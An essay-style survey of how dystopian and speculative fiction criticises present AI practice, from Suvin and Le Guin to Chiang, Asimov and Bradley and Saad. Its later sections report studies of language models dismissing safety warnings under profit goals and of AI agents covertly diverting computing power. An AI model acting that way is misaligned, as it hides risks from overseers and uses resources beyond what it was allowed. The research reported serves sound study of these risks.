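# Speculative and dystopian futures as a method of criticism in machine ethics

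## What does it mean to criticise the present through an imagined future?

Writers who object to some present-day technology often make their case by describing an imagined future, usually a bad one, in which a current practice has spread or hardened. Novelists do it, and so do philosophers, campaigners and the staff of research institutes. The habit is especially common in writing about robots and artificial intelligence (AI). An ordinary case shows how it goes. Many landlords now buy a score on each applicant from a tenant-screening company, and the applicant seldom learns how the company arrived at the number. A writer who dislikes this might move the practice forward by about twenty years and begin a story with this sentence:

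> By 2045 nobody in the city could rent a room, see a doctor or take a job unless the company's score allowed it.

A reader learns no facts about 2045 from the sentence, because the writer invented both the city and the company. Most readers would still think it was about something real, but if pressed they would probably disagree about what.

### Terms

Stories of this kind bear on machine ethics in its wider sense. In the narrow sense, machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave morally, such as what a self-driving car should do when every option hurts somebody. The wider sense also covers how people should build, use and treat machines. The tenant score falls under it even though nobody supposes that a score has duties.

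The wider sense also includes the question of whether people could owe anything to a machine. Philosophers call a being that can be owed consideration a moral patient, as distinct from a moral agent, which can make moral choices. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) ask how far AI systems might count as patients. Their evidence includes three novels about artificial people, among them Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*. They call the novels "epistemic instruments", meaning that readers can gain new knowledge from them as well as illustrations of what philosophers already knew. That is a strong claim for fiction, and its plausibility depends on what readers are supposed to learn.

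Much of the recent writing concerns language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Engineers train these large statistical models on text to predict what comes next, and the models can then write, answer questions and operate other software.

Extrapolation means extending a present trend, practice or rule into the future while choosing other things to hold fixed. The tenant story extends the reach of the score but holds fixed the law, the habits of doctors and employers, and the patience of everyone the score excludes. Speculative fiction, which includes science fiction, is set in worlds that differ from ours in some stated way. A dystopia is an imagined society that its author presents as much worse than the reader's own. Cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction dating from the 1980s, combines advanced computing with poverty and corporations more powerful than governments. The tenant story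 would fit this genre.

Imagined cases outside literature include thought experiments and scenarios. A thought experiment tests a principle, a concept or a claim about what is possible. A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go, whether or not it is claimed to be likely. Many professionals who write scenarios for organisations make no such claim. Mechanical Dolphin's *It's not about tomorrow, 1* (2021), an essay on scenario work, recommends choosing futures by how usefully they challenge people's understanding of the present, rather than by how probable they are. *AI 2027*, a 2025 account, with dates, of how superhuman AI might arrive, is closer to a prediction.

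A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or probability that lets others check it. "There is a one-in-ten chance that by 2045 a single firm's score will decide most tenancies in some city of a million people" is a forecast. The first sentence of the tenant story also has a date, but a novelist who writes "by 2045" isn't claiming that the events will happen by then.

### Three claims in the same words

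A writer could use the sentence about the score to make at least three different claims, and the wording does not settle which.

| Claim | What the sentence then means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Landlords already turn people away on the strength of a number that nobody will explain to them, and this is wrong. | Applicants can in fact see and contest their scores, or the practice wrongs nobody. |
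| Possibility | A city could come to run this way. | The arrangement contradicts itself, or no company could get the data or the power. |
| Likelihood | Some city probably will run this way by about 2045. | The trend stalls, a law stops it, or similar predictions have a poor record. |

If a parliament in 2030 forbade doctors and employers to consult the score, the likelihood claim would be seriously weakened, but the criticism of today's landlords would be unaffected. If the screening companies instead published their methods tomorrow and started hearing appeals, the criticism would lose much of its force, while the city in the story would remain about as possible as before. Likelihood implies possibility but not the reverse, and neither follows from the fact that a present practice is wrong.

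People sometimes object to a practice more for what it is leading to than for anything it does now. Such an objection sounds like a criticism of the present, but it includes a claim that a particular future is likely, and that claim needs evidence.

In *Science Fiction and the Novum*, the literary critic Darko Suvin (1977) distinguishes two kinds of possibility. "Ideal" possibility covers anything thinkable without self-contradiction, while "real" possibility covers what could happen in the author's own world or according to the science of the author's culture. He demands ideal possibility of every science fiction story and real possibility only of near-future and "hard" (technically strict) ones. A story about an omnipotent being fails even the weaker test, because of the old puzzle about whether such a being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift. A writer who wants to warn people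 about AI presumably needs real possibility, since freedom from contradiction alone gives nobody much reason to act.

### The trip out and back

Literary theorists have mostly defended the first reading, that the future is a way of criticising the present. Suvin gave the standard version in a 1972 essay, and Canavan (2016), in *The "Suvin Event"*, judges that both his followers and his critics have worked within its terms ever since. In the revised text, *Estrangement and Cognition*, Suvin (1979) defines science fiction as the literature of cognitive estrangement, which makes the familiar strange so that the reader can examine it.

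The idea of estrangement comes from the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky and the German playwright Bertolt Brecht. To estrange something is to show it so that the audience recognises it but still finds it unfamiliar. Brecht's model was Galileo watching a chandelier swing. Galileo discovered the rules of its motion by looking at it as if he had not expected it and could not explain it.

Suvin's definition requires science fiction to be both strange and cognitive, meaning that the strange thing has to make sense by reasoning the reader could follow. A fairy tale with a flying carpet is strange, but its teller doesn't try to reconcile the carpet with gravity, so the reader learns nothing new about either. A realistic novel has the reasoning but not the strangeness.

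In the 1977 essay, Suvin explains how the effect comes about. Each story centres on a novum (Latin for "new thing", a term he took from the philosopher Ernst Bloch), an innovation important enough to change the whole world of the tale or at least crucial parts of it. In the tenant story, the novum is a score that governs everything. To follow the plot, readers have to work out how the city differs from what they consider normal. They then look back at their own society from the city's point of view. When a woman pleads with a hospital clerk who cannot tell her why her score fell, a reader who filled in a rental application last month may recognise the encounter. Suvin calls this back-and-forth a feedback oscillation, and he locates the genre's value in the second step, the analogy to the author's present, rather than in prediction.

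In *SF and the Genological Jungle*, Suvin (1973) still accepted two models of science fiction, one that extends a trend forward and one that works by analogy. By 1977 he wanted the definition of science fiction as extrapolation "decently and deeply buried". He argues that an author cannot extend one human relationship a generation into the future against an unchanging background, because the background also changes, partly because people have intentions about it. On this view, Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is about 1948. Suvin expects some of the genre's many guesses to come true by chance, and he advises critics neither to exalt the genre for the correct ones nor to condemn it for the rest.

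The argument works against anyone who extends a single trend for decades and calls the result a forecast. It is weaker against short-range forecasts that let several things vary at once, which Suvin does not really consider. He also does not keep strictly to criticism himself. In the 1979 text he describes twentieth-century science fiction as a diagnosis, a warning and, above all, a map of possible alternatives. A diagnosis is about the present, but a map of alternatives consists of claims about what is possible, and a warning is hard to make sense of unless the danger has some chance of arriving.

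### Describing without predicting

The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin reached a similar position. Her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969) takes place on a planet whose people are androgynous, and some readers read it as a prediction. Le Guin (1976) replied in her *Introduction to The Left Hand of Darkness*, "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive."

Le Guin describes extrapolation as taking a present trend, purifying and intensifying it, and extending it into the future. She compares this to feeding mice large doses of a concentrated food additive to predict what will happen to people who eat a little of it for years. The result is nearly always cancer. She thinks strict extrapolation ends about as predictably, somewhere between the loss of human liberty and the end of life on Earth.

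In Le Guin's comparison, a high-dose test can show that a substance can cause cancer in mice, but it is a poor guide to how many people will fall ill at ordinary doses. Similarly, an extrapolated dystopia may show what a practice could do if nothing checked it, but not what it will do. Suppose strict extrapolation ends in disaster nine times in ten, whether the trend is dangerous or harmless. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so by Bayes' rule, learning that a particular story ended in disaster does not change the odds that its trend is dangerous. If Le Guin is right about how such stories end, readers can learn about the method from a gloomy ending, but hardly anything about the trend.

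Le Guin calls her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* a thought experiment. The writer supposes that something is true and sees what follows, as Mary Shelley did with a young doctor who makes a human being in his laboratory. Le Guin cites the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, whose most famous thought experiment involves a cat whose survival depends on a single atomic event. She thinks it shows that nobody can predict the future at the quantum level. Physicists would more often say that he meant to expose an absurdity in the quantum theory of his day. That reading suits her purpose at least as well, because it means he was criticising something that already existed. Her androgynes are likewise an observation about present people, who she thinks are already androgynous in certain lights.

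### The present as somebody's past

Suvin and Le Guin explain how an invented world can point back at ours, but not why it is so often a future one, when an island or another planet would do. To explain this, the critic Fredric Jameson (1982) argues in *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?* that science fiction's mock futures serve the purpose of "transforming our own present into the determinate past of something yet to come".

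Jameson argues that science fiction helps readers see the present, which is hard to see directly. The present contains too many people and objects for anyone to survey, and habit, private fantasy and media stereotypes obscure most of what is left, so a writer has to approach it indirectly. He thinks Raymond Chandler's detective novels did this by holding the reader's attention with a puzzle while showing the real Los Angeles in the background. In science fiction the distant world is the distraction, and on returning from it the reader sees supermarkets and the Pentagon as the remains of an earlier age. Jameson rejects the more familiar defence of the genre, that it trains readers to cope with rapid change. He observes that the gleaming automated cities meant to provide this training have themselves dated, and are now the future that one moment of our past imagined.

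A historian in the tenant story's city might remark that in the 2020s a landlord could still overrule the number. The remark presents today's arrangement as a stage that people passed through, and a reader may start to wonder who decided that they should. Jameson adds that this happens whether the imagined future is cheerful or grim. If so, writers who choose dystopia must want something more than this effect, perhaps alarm.

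The second half of Jameson's thesis is that science fiction, through its failures, demonstrates our inability to imagine a future radically different from what we know. He finds the limits of a writer's ideology most plainly in the stock endings, where a bomb destroys everything or a totalitarian state never changes. His example of a contradictory dystopia is *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Orwell gives its rulers complete technological control but also maintains that science withers without freedom of thought, and Jameson says these cannot both be true. Orwell has a partial reply, since a forbidden book in the novel explains that the regime still tolerates empirical thinking in war and police work. But even if Jameson is right, he has undermined only the claim that such a future is possible. A reader could accept that Orwell's state would break down and still recognise the habits of 1948 in it.

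### What the criticism depends on

All three writers reason from texts, and none measured what readers take away. Simon Spiegel doubts that science fiction usually has the effect Suvin describes. In *Things made strange*, Spiegel (2008) argues that the genre's main formal operation is to make the alien look ordinary, which he calls naturalization, rather than to make the ordinary look alien. A novelist has to get readers to accept the all-powerful score as a normal part of the city before the plot can move. If readers do no more than accept it, the story may have accustomed them to the thing it was meant to attack.

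Criticising the present through an imagined future also requires a reader who knows what the present is like. Jo Lindsay Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), thinks that fiction about AI often fails here. In one of Walton's examples, a story by Jeff Hewitt, a language model holds the complete text of every work its makers gave it. Real models generally do not store their training texts that way, although they can reproduce some passages. Many people believe that they do, so the story's departure from reality cannot make anything seem strange to those readers, and it confirms their mistake. Walton concludes that recent science fiction has generally been a poor place to think about the ethics of AI, and that the stories which succeed do so despite the genre.

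Criticism also needs a moral premise. Le Guin says that she is describing and expressly denies that she is prescribing. A description becomes a criticism only when somebody adds a standard that the thing described fails to meet. The tenant story can make a reader notice the unexplained number, but it cannot by itself establish that a landlord owes anyone an explanation. A landlord might read the same story and admire the efficiency. Suvin came to a similar view of his own theory. In a 2014 postscript to the essay on estrangement, he calls his early horizon naive and says that nobody can settle what counts as cognition without an explicit set of values, which for him are those of the exploited classes.

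Readers can accept the structure of his point without sharing his politics. *Critical Future Studies* (Godhe and Goode, 2018), which examines the futures that circulate in popular culture and policy, turns it into three questions about any imagined future: who would want to live there, who would thrive and who would suffer, and who had the standing to describe it. The first two are easy to answer for the city of 2045, since the company's shareholders would do well and people with low scores would not, while the third is about the writer.

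## How does extending a trend expose what is wrong now?

A writer who criticises a practice by extending it into the future must decide five things: which feature of the present to take, what rule its growth follows, what else stays the same, whose life to show in the resulting future, and how to bring the reader back to the original feature. A small invented case helps show how each decision can go wrong.

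Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores every job applicant from 0 to 100, and the chain interviews only those who score above 60. One applicant has spent two years away from work nursing her father. The software treats long gaps in employment as a sign of unreliability and gives her 48, so the chain rejects her without giving a reason.

### From one employer to a whole city

The writer first needs a feature that the software really has and that is part of what makes the case wrong. The feature to extend here is that a single vendor can sell the same judgement to a thousand employers, since no recruiter could judge all their applicants at once. "Algorithms" is too broad, because a spelling checker uses one too. The missing reason is not specific to software either, because human recruiters also turn people away without giving one. If a recruiter could replace the software in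 the story and leave the reader just as angry, the complaint is about hiring in general.

A writer can base the rule of growth on a curve or a mechanism. Curves are quick to draw but tend to give impossible results if extended too far. If 5 per cent of employers use the score and the share doubles every two years, it reaches 80 per cent after eight years and an impossible 160 per cent after ten. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay that looks forward to companies run by machines, acknowledges that extrapolation is accurate only for a limited time, yet in the same sentence relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to hold for many more years.

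When an imagined future includes a mechanism, readers can dispute how it works. In the example, employers tell the vendor how their hires turned out, so the score improves with each new customer, and employers who don't use it hire worse people. Landlords and lenders want to know something similar, whether a person will keep earning, so they buy the score too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base a much larger argument on this kind of competitive pressure. They expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that let AI make decisions, including hiring decisions.

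Competition can also limit the spread of a single score. If the score undervalues people who have nursed their parents, a rival chain could hire them and profit. A writer who has one score take over the city needs to explain why no rival does this. Perhaps the rival closed its personnel department years ago and has no other way to tell which low scorers would be good workers.

The writer must next decide what to hold fixed. In a December 2017 talk at a hackers' conference, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross gave his recipe for fiction set ten years ahead. About 90 per cent of that world already exists, because buildings, cars and most of the people last that long. Another 9 per cent follows from physical limits and manufacturers' published plans, and the last 1 per cent is unforeseen. By 2017 he thought the proportions had moved to 80, 15 and 5. The figures are a novelist's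 rule of thumb, but they may help explain why a story that changes one thing and freezes the rest becomes dated sooner than it used to.

Writers can also assume a constant rate of change without noticing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. In the scoring example, the writer keeps the law unchanged, which is unrealistic because a legislature would probably act before the score reached everybody. This would be a serious omission in a forecast, but it may be the point of a piece of criticism, because the story then shows how far present law would let the practice go.

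Once the score has spread, the woman is judged by her 48 wherever she applies. Suppose ten employers each turn away half of their applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. If all ten buy the same score and set the same cut-off, the chance is one in two, although no single employer has become stricter. She is then refused a flat and a loan because of the same score.

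A story also needs people who run the system, and writers often make them villains. If the vendor has a sadistic chief executive, readers may conclude that a nicer one would solve the problem. Benjanun Sriduangkaew's novel *Machine's Last Testament* (2020) opens with a scene close to this example, in which an immigration agent refuses a war refugee asylum because he is not likely enough to become a productive citizen. The agent was a refugee herself and took the job hoping to help. *Retro Shock*, an essay in the magazine Strange Matters on the state of cyberpunk, praises the novel for showing clearly throughout how its characters persuade themselves that their world is good. The scoring city could have a landlord who likes the woman but whose mortgage forbids tenants who score below 60.

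To bring the reader back to the present, the writer can put something in the city that already exists, such as the supermarket's refusal letter, word for word. This can fail if the city is so bad that one unexplained score looks mild beside it. A useful check is to restate the complaint without the future. A firm turned a woman away for nursing her father and would not tell her so, which was wrong before anybody extended the trend. The complaint about the shared score is harder to make about a town where one employer in twenty uses it. In that town, the complaint is a reason to watch how many customers one vendor has, and its urgency comes from the claim that the score will spread.

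### The company inside the monster

The best-known cyberpunk-style argument about AI works backwards from a future that other people fear to the part of the present they have extended. In that future, a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, pursues a single goal and destroys humanity as a side effect.

In his December 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang borrows an example from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. An AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them and eventually replaces civilisation with strawberry fields. The story is usually told with paperclips. Chiang argues that technology start-ups already behave like this AI, pursuing a single goal and exponential growth with no concern for what gets in the way.

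Chiang had found it odd that these imagined machines could solve any problem but never considered whether their actions were a good idea. He calls this missing ability insight, and it then struck him that corporations lack it too. Their managers presumably have it, but the market rewards them for replacing their own judgement of what is good with whatever sells. The machines in the stories also have no off switch, and in his view the internet companies were hardly regulated. He finds it ironic that people want to make AI "friendly" when nobody managed to make Facebook or Amazon friendly.

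Chiang does not think that the people who voice these fears are lying. If the fear were a trick to distract the public, he says, Mark Zuckerberg ought to have been spreading it, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang thinks technologists cannot conceive of moderation as a virtue, so they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He himself worries about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without giving it up.

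Stross used the same comparison that month for a different purpose. He calls corporations old, slow AIs, and jokingly dates the invention of AI to between 1553 and 1844, when a British act let anyone register a company for a fee. Each company has an open goal, such as making beer or selling insurance, and a hidden goal common to all companies, which is to bring in revenue. It usually pursues revenue through the open goal, but sometimes it changes its surroundings so that the money comes in regardless.

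Stross's main example is the car. Manufacturers, oil firms, road builders and insurers together obtained laws and suburbs that suited them, and road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. He grants that regulation gave cars seat belts and crumple zones, but regulators often come from the industry they are supposed to control, and they tend to act late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices, which tell visitors that a website is tracking them, would have been useful in the mid-1990s but took effect in 2011. Stross treats the history of companies as evidence of how software built by companies will behave, not as a reason to think AI is harmless.

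*Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) shifts the comparison from behaviour to authority. Davis uses "sovereignty" to mean the power to make the final decision. Drawing on the scholar Joshua Barkan, he says that states created corporations by law and gave them the rights of citizens without the duties. He argues that companies developing general AI are trying to turn this legal status into an authority that answers to no state. He thinks they are driven by a wish for the Singularity, which he defines as a merger of human minds with machines that would let executives keep their wealth and power forever. He describes the outcome as possible rather than probable.

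His evidence includes a Google-backed company founded to "solve" death and the investor Peter Thiel's support for artificial islands outside any country's territory. These examples show what interests a few rich men, but not that a wish for immortality guides the work of thousands of engineers, since ordinary profit would explain most of it. The argument about authority does not depend on this motive, however. In the scoring city, a private vendor effectively decides who may live there, and the effect on the woman who scored 48 would be much the same whatever the owner's motive.

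### Where the comparison breaks

Chiang's essay can be right about companies whether or not AI is dangerous, but he also uses the comparison to argue against the danger, writing that the fears, although genuine, need not reflect a real threat. Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts the resemblance but denies that it is evidence against the danger. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, he points out, but nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. Some likeness is to be expected, because companies and superintelligences would both be optimisers, systems that push relentlessly towards one result, as are evolution and electoral politics. Alexander also argues that the habits of Silicon Valley's billionaires cannot explain where the worry came from, because it began with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer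 Eliezer Yudkowsky before the billionaires took it up.

Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only as a way to discuss it. That defends most of the essay, but not the sentence about the threat. Chiang defends that sentence separately by arguing that superintelligence is so vague an idea that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who proves theorems all day. But if superintelligence could take any form, some of those forms are dangerous. Chiang and Stross also thought in 2017 that self-directed AI was a long way off. That is no longer a reason for calm, because companies now delegate long tasks to AI agents.

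The comparison also poses a problem for people who are worried about AI. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the standard argument for catastrophe. The resulting argument is that corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can, so they ought to end up controlling the future at our expense. Most people do not believe this, so anyone who accepts the original argument has to explain how AI differs from corporations. The group suggests some possible differences: corporations are made of people who can rein them in, and they may not be clever or coherent enough.

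Dependence on people is probably the most important of these. A company that decided to cover the Earth in strawberries would need staff to do it, and they could refuse, talk to a newspaper or go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues think the whole economy has worked this way. Markets and states have served people fairly well because they needed people's work, and AI could remove that need. If that is right, companies lose this check on them as they replace their employees, and Chiang's fear and the fear he was explaining away start to look like the same problem.

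An experiment offers some evidence of what happens when software takes over the employees' judgement. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight language models the role of a manufacturer's financial assistant and showed them documents containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, while the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the reporting threshold. Some prompts also contained a paragraph that made profit the main objective and warned against both overreacting and missing real risks. Over 3,600 trials, that paragraph raised the share of answers that dismissed the warning by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to tell the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent.

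Three of the eight models hardly changed, so the effect is not inevitable. The cases were deliberately borderline, so dismissing one was not always a mistake. In a follow-up with four models, instructions to maximise efficiency or growth changed the answers at least as much as instructions to maximise profit did, while an instruction to put safety first had almost no effect. The result supports the claim that ordinary business goals can make some models less cautious without anyone asking for it, which is a narrower claim than Chiang's.

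Regulation carries over only partly to AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, proposes a corporate form called the "A-corp", which would let the law confiscate the assets of a misbehaving agent's company and dissolve it. One objection is that this would give resources to an AI that was only pretending to behave. The paper's reply is that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways.

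The economist Gabor Pinter asks whether the competition that restrains companies would also restrain their software. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), he models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power to an unauthorised task. Diversion raises the return on the computing power still in productive use, which draws agents back to their work. But it also raises the risk of a loss that everybody shares. That loss reduces production more than it reduces the agent's reward for diverting, so the risk makes diversion relatively more attractive. An economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. With plausible numbers the model gives a low level for now, but Pinter got the numbers by asking AI models for them.

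The difference in speed is mostly a problem for people who find the comparison reassuring. The introductory site AISafety.info calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense. They can divide up a large task, but each step still happens at human speed. They also gain less and less from extra staff. If the quality of people's plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 plans is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. A manager then has to recognise the best one. Software may have neither limit, so our centuries of living with corporations are weak evidence that we could live with a superintelligence. Greater speed also strengthens Stross's point about late regulation, since a law that arrives fifteen years after a slow system is unlikely to keep up with a fast one.

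People's conclusions from the comparison also depend on what they already think of companies. The essay in Edge calls corporations sociopaths that have nevertheless done a great deal of good. Its writer expects machine-run corporations to provide cheaper goods and more leisure, and is much more afraid of a superintelligent government.

### Has cyberpunk stopped working?

Chiang's and Stross's argument is close to the oldest idea in cyberpunk, that companies are what we should fear. Some critics think readers now know this idea too well. *Retro Shock* uses the video game *Cyberpunk 2077* (2020) as its main example. The game adapts a 1988 role-playing game set in 2013, and the critic finds that it relies on clichés throughout. Its villains run a Japanese conglomerate because Americans in the 1980s feared that Japan would dominate the world economy. The game kept these villains even though Japan's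 long stagnation in the 1990s had ended that fear.

In terms of the five steps, the game extends a present that no longer exists, so its player has no present to return to. Familiarity also weakens the estrangement, since players already recognize neon, rain and an evil conglomerate. *Retro Shock* does not reject the genre, though. Besides Sriduangkaew's novel, its critic recommends *Devs* (2020), a slow television series about a technology company with a giant statue of the founder's dead daughter on its lawn. Both start from something recent, and the critic's evidence seems to count more against copying old cyberpunk than against cyberpunk itself.

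In *If everyone believes the future is dystopian*, the designer Freyja Sewell objects to the dominance of cyberpunk. She thinks that many people now equate science fiction with this vision, which a narrow group of mostly white Western men created half a century ago, and that it hides other futures, such as Octavia Butler's living spaceships. She also fears that a society which expects a cyberpunk future will build it, and she cites flip phones and the metaverse, which designers copied from science fiction. These examples show people copying gadgets, but they are weak evidence that people would copy a class structure. Still, *A Cyberpunk 2077 perspective on the prediction and understanding of future technology* (Bordallo López and Álvarez Casado, 2023) discusses the game's implants and self-aware AI and lists the research that would bring them closer.

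Davis complains that cheerful and grim futures alike tend to present technology as developing by itself, beyond anyone's control. A writer makes this mistake at the second step, by giving the trend a rule of growth that leaves people out. In the scoring city, the trend grows through a series of purchases, and somebody could have decided differently at each one.

Sewell's alternative could be just as critical, if Jameson is right that cheerful futures also change how readers see the present. A writer could set the scoring story in a city where all applicants can read and correct their files before an employer sees them, and where the woman who nursed her father has added a note to hers in her own words. Readers would then return to a present in which applicants still get letters like the supermarket's.

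## How has machine ethics used invented futures?

Writers on machine ethics in the narrow sense, which concerns a machine's own conduct, have often argued through Isaac Asimov's stories. Asimov's robots obey three laws, set out in "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or the Second.

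### A robot walking in circles

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They need the selenium to stay alive, but they give the order casually and nobody tells Speedy how important it is. Something near the pool would damage the robot, and because Speedy was expensive, its makers have given it an unusually strong Third Law. It walks towards the pool until the danger turns it back, then walks away until the order turns it round again, and it ends up circling.

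As an illustration, suppose the order pulls Speedy forward with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 100/r, where r is its distance from the pool in metres. The two forces balance where 100/r = 2, which is 50 metres from the pool. An emphatic order with a strength of 20 would have moved the balance to 5 metres. In the story, one of the engineers ends the deadlock by putting his own life in danger, which works because the First Law outweighs both other forces.

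The laws as worded would not make Speedy circle. The Third Law always gives way to the Second, so a robot that followed the text would fetch the selenium and accept the damage. Speedy circles because its makers built it to weigh the two laws against each other instead of ranking them strictly. A strict ranking would fix this, but then even the most casual order would be enough to make a robot destroy itself. Neither design looks acceptable, and anyone who wants the laws to hold in every situation has to account for this case even though it is invented.

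Asimov repeatedly wrote about cases that exposed the limits of his laws of robotics. HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) discusses one from his novel *The Naked Sun*, in which one robot poisons an arrow without knowing that the substance is poison, and a second robot, also unaware of the poison, hands the arrow to a boy. Neither robot knowingly harms anyone. The podcast's host adds that Asimov understood those limits very well and used them to drive his plots.

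### Anderson's case against the laws

In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics* (2005), the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued that Asimov had rejected his own laws in a later story, "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). She was responding to the belief, common among people new to machine ethics, that Asimov has already solved it. The story's hero, Andrew, is a household robot with a gift for carving wood. With the help of the family's youngest daughter, Little Miss, he wins the right to earn money from his work and then, in court, his freedom.

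The laws still bind him after that. While he is on his way to a library, some bullies order him to undress and then to take himself apart. He has to obey because the Second Law strictly outranks the Third. That ranking would have cured Speedy, but here it requires him to destroy himself. He cannot fight back because he might injure the bullies, which the First Law forbids. Little Miss's son arrives just in time to stop them.

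Anderson argues that the laws are unacceptable whether or not robots matter morally. She first supposes that a robot is like Andrew. Philosophers have proposed tests for moral standing, such as the ability to suffer, self-consciousness, or the ability to want the thing one claims a right to. Andrew passes most of them. He says that carving makes the circuits of his brain flow more easily, he quivers in front of the bullies, and he tells a judge that he wishes for freedom. Anderson concludes that laws that make such a being a slave are immoral, and she thinks Asimov meant his American readers to remember their own history of slavery.

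Anderson then supposes that robots do not matter morally. Immanuel Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly but should still treat them kindly, because cruelty to animals makes people harder towards one another. She extends this to robots that look or act like us. The Three Laws let people abuse such robots, so the laws are a bad basis for machine ethics in this case too. Her later chapter is titled *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011).

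The first half of the argument is sound as a conditional claim that if a machine is like Andrew, it should not have to obey bullies. Asimov could decide that Andrew has feelings, but no engineer can decide that for a real machine. Anderson admits this, since a robot could imitate every sign of feeling. In the story, Little Miss says that she can't see inside her father either, and that nobody can ask for more than reactions like their own. That standard was easier to accept before machines could talk. Pasandi and Pasandi recount how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, decided in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was sentient. Its replies to him had included a claim to be aware of its existence. Other researchers objected that it was completing patterns learned from human conversation, which is full of such remarks.

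The second half depends on the claim that abusing humanlike machines makes people treat other people worse. In the story, the bullies go on to insult the man who rescues Andrew, but a scene Asimov invented isn't evidence for that claim. Testing it would require studying people who have mistreated real robots. A simpler objection is that the laws govern robots' behavior, not people's. But as Anderson observes, the laws left Andrew unable to stop the bullies. A separate law against abusing robots would give him some protection.

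Anderson would start with a machine that only advises people, because its designers need not decide whether the machine itself has moral status. She favours a set of duties that can outweigh one another, with the machine learning how to settle conflicts from experts' judgements of particular cases. In a joint interview, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues describe the aim as ethical machines that do not depend on preloaded, hierarchical laws. Speedy's duties could also outweigh one another, so this approach depends heavily on the machine learning the right weights.

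### What readers feel for Klara

Novelists have written many more cases like Andrew's, and some philosophers treat them as evidence about what people might owe a machine. Pasandi and Pasandi rely most heavily on *Klara and the Sun*. Klara, an artificial companion for a child, narrates all of its roughly 300 pages, and readers come to care what happens to her, although Ishiguro never settles whether she is conscious. Pasandi and Pasandi conclude that moral concern can arise without proof of an inner life.

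This is probably true of readers. But readers also grieve for Anna Karenina, to whom nobody owes anything, so their grief cannot show that we would owe anything to a machine like Klara. The novel may be better evidence of how easily a machine with a gentle voice could win our concern, whether or not it deserved it.

Fiction does better at separating ideas that people confuse. Stenseke (2022), in *The Morality of Artificial Friends in Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun*, points out that having moral status does not make a being a moral agent. Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* approaches the distinction from the other side, through an android, Adam, who reports a crime that his owner helped to conceal. Pasandi and Pasandi read the novel as a question about whether a machine that acts on moral convictions thereby gains a claim on us. As Anderson observes, small children have rights without duties, so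 moral status does not require agency. It is less clear whether agency is enough for moral status, but readers who side with Adam at least learn what they are inclined to think.

Walton objects to some of these stories on political grounds. Someone who lived near daily massacres and came across a genre that invited sympathy for the weapons would wonder why the storytellers had ignored the dead. The objection is fair when a story is about the feelings of a military drone, but weaker when it is about a household robot, unless sympathy for machines leaves people with less concern for each other.

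Backman-Daniels (2025), in *Science Fiction as a Guide for AI, Personhood, and Moral Consideration*, recommends consulting science fiction on these questions. One of the cases is "White Christmas" (2014), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a technician breaks the will of a digital copy of a woman by making the copy live through six months of empty solitude in a few seconds. The copy then agrees to run the original woman's house.

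### The company that made Emma

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) develop a similar story at length in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match human ones. They argue that if people could wrong the system, aligning it probably would wrong it.

In their story, AI causes a string of catastrophes in the late 2030s, and governments ban any model more advanced than GPT-7. The ban does not cover whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of the brain's causal structure, and by 2080 a company named OpenMind is pursuing it. OpenMind combines scans of thousands of volunteers into an emulation called Emma. Her mind starts as a jumble, passes through something like dreaming or psychosis, and becomes coherent after millions of subjective years.

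OpenMind then makes her safe to sell. It lets her believe she has escaped and gives her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory and adjusts her. It makes her feel fear or stress whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. For office work, it resets her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two years of ordinary time. The product goes on sale with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

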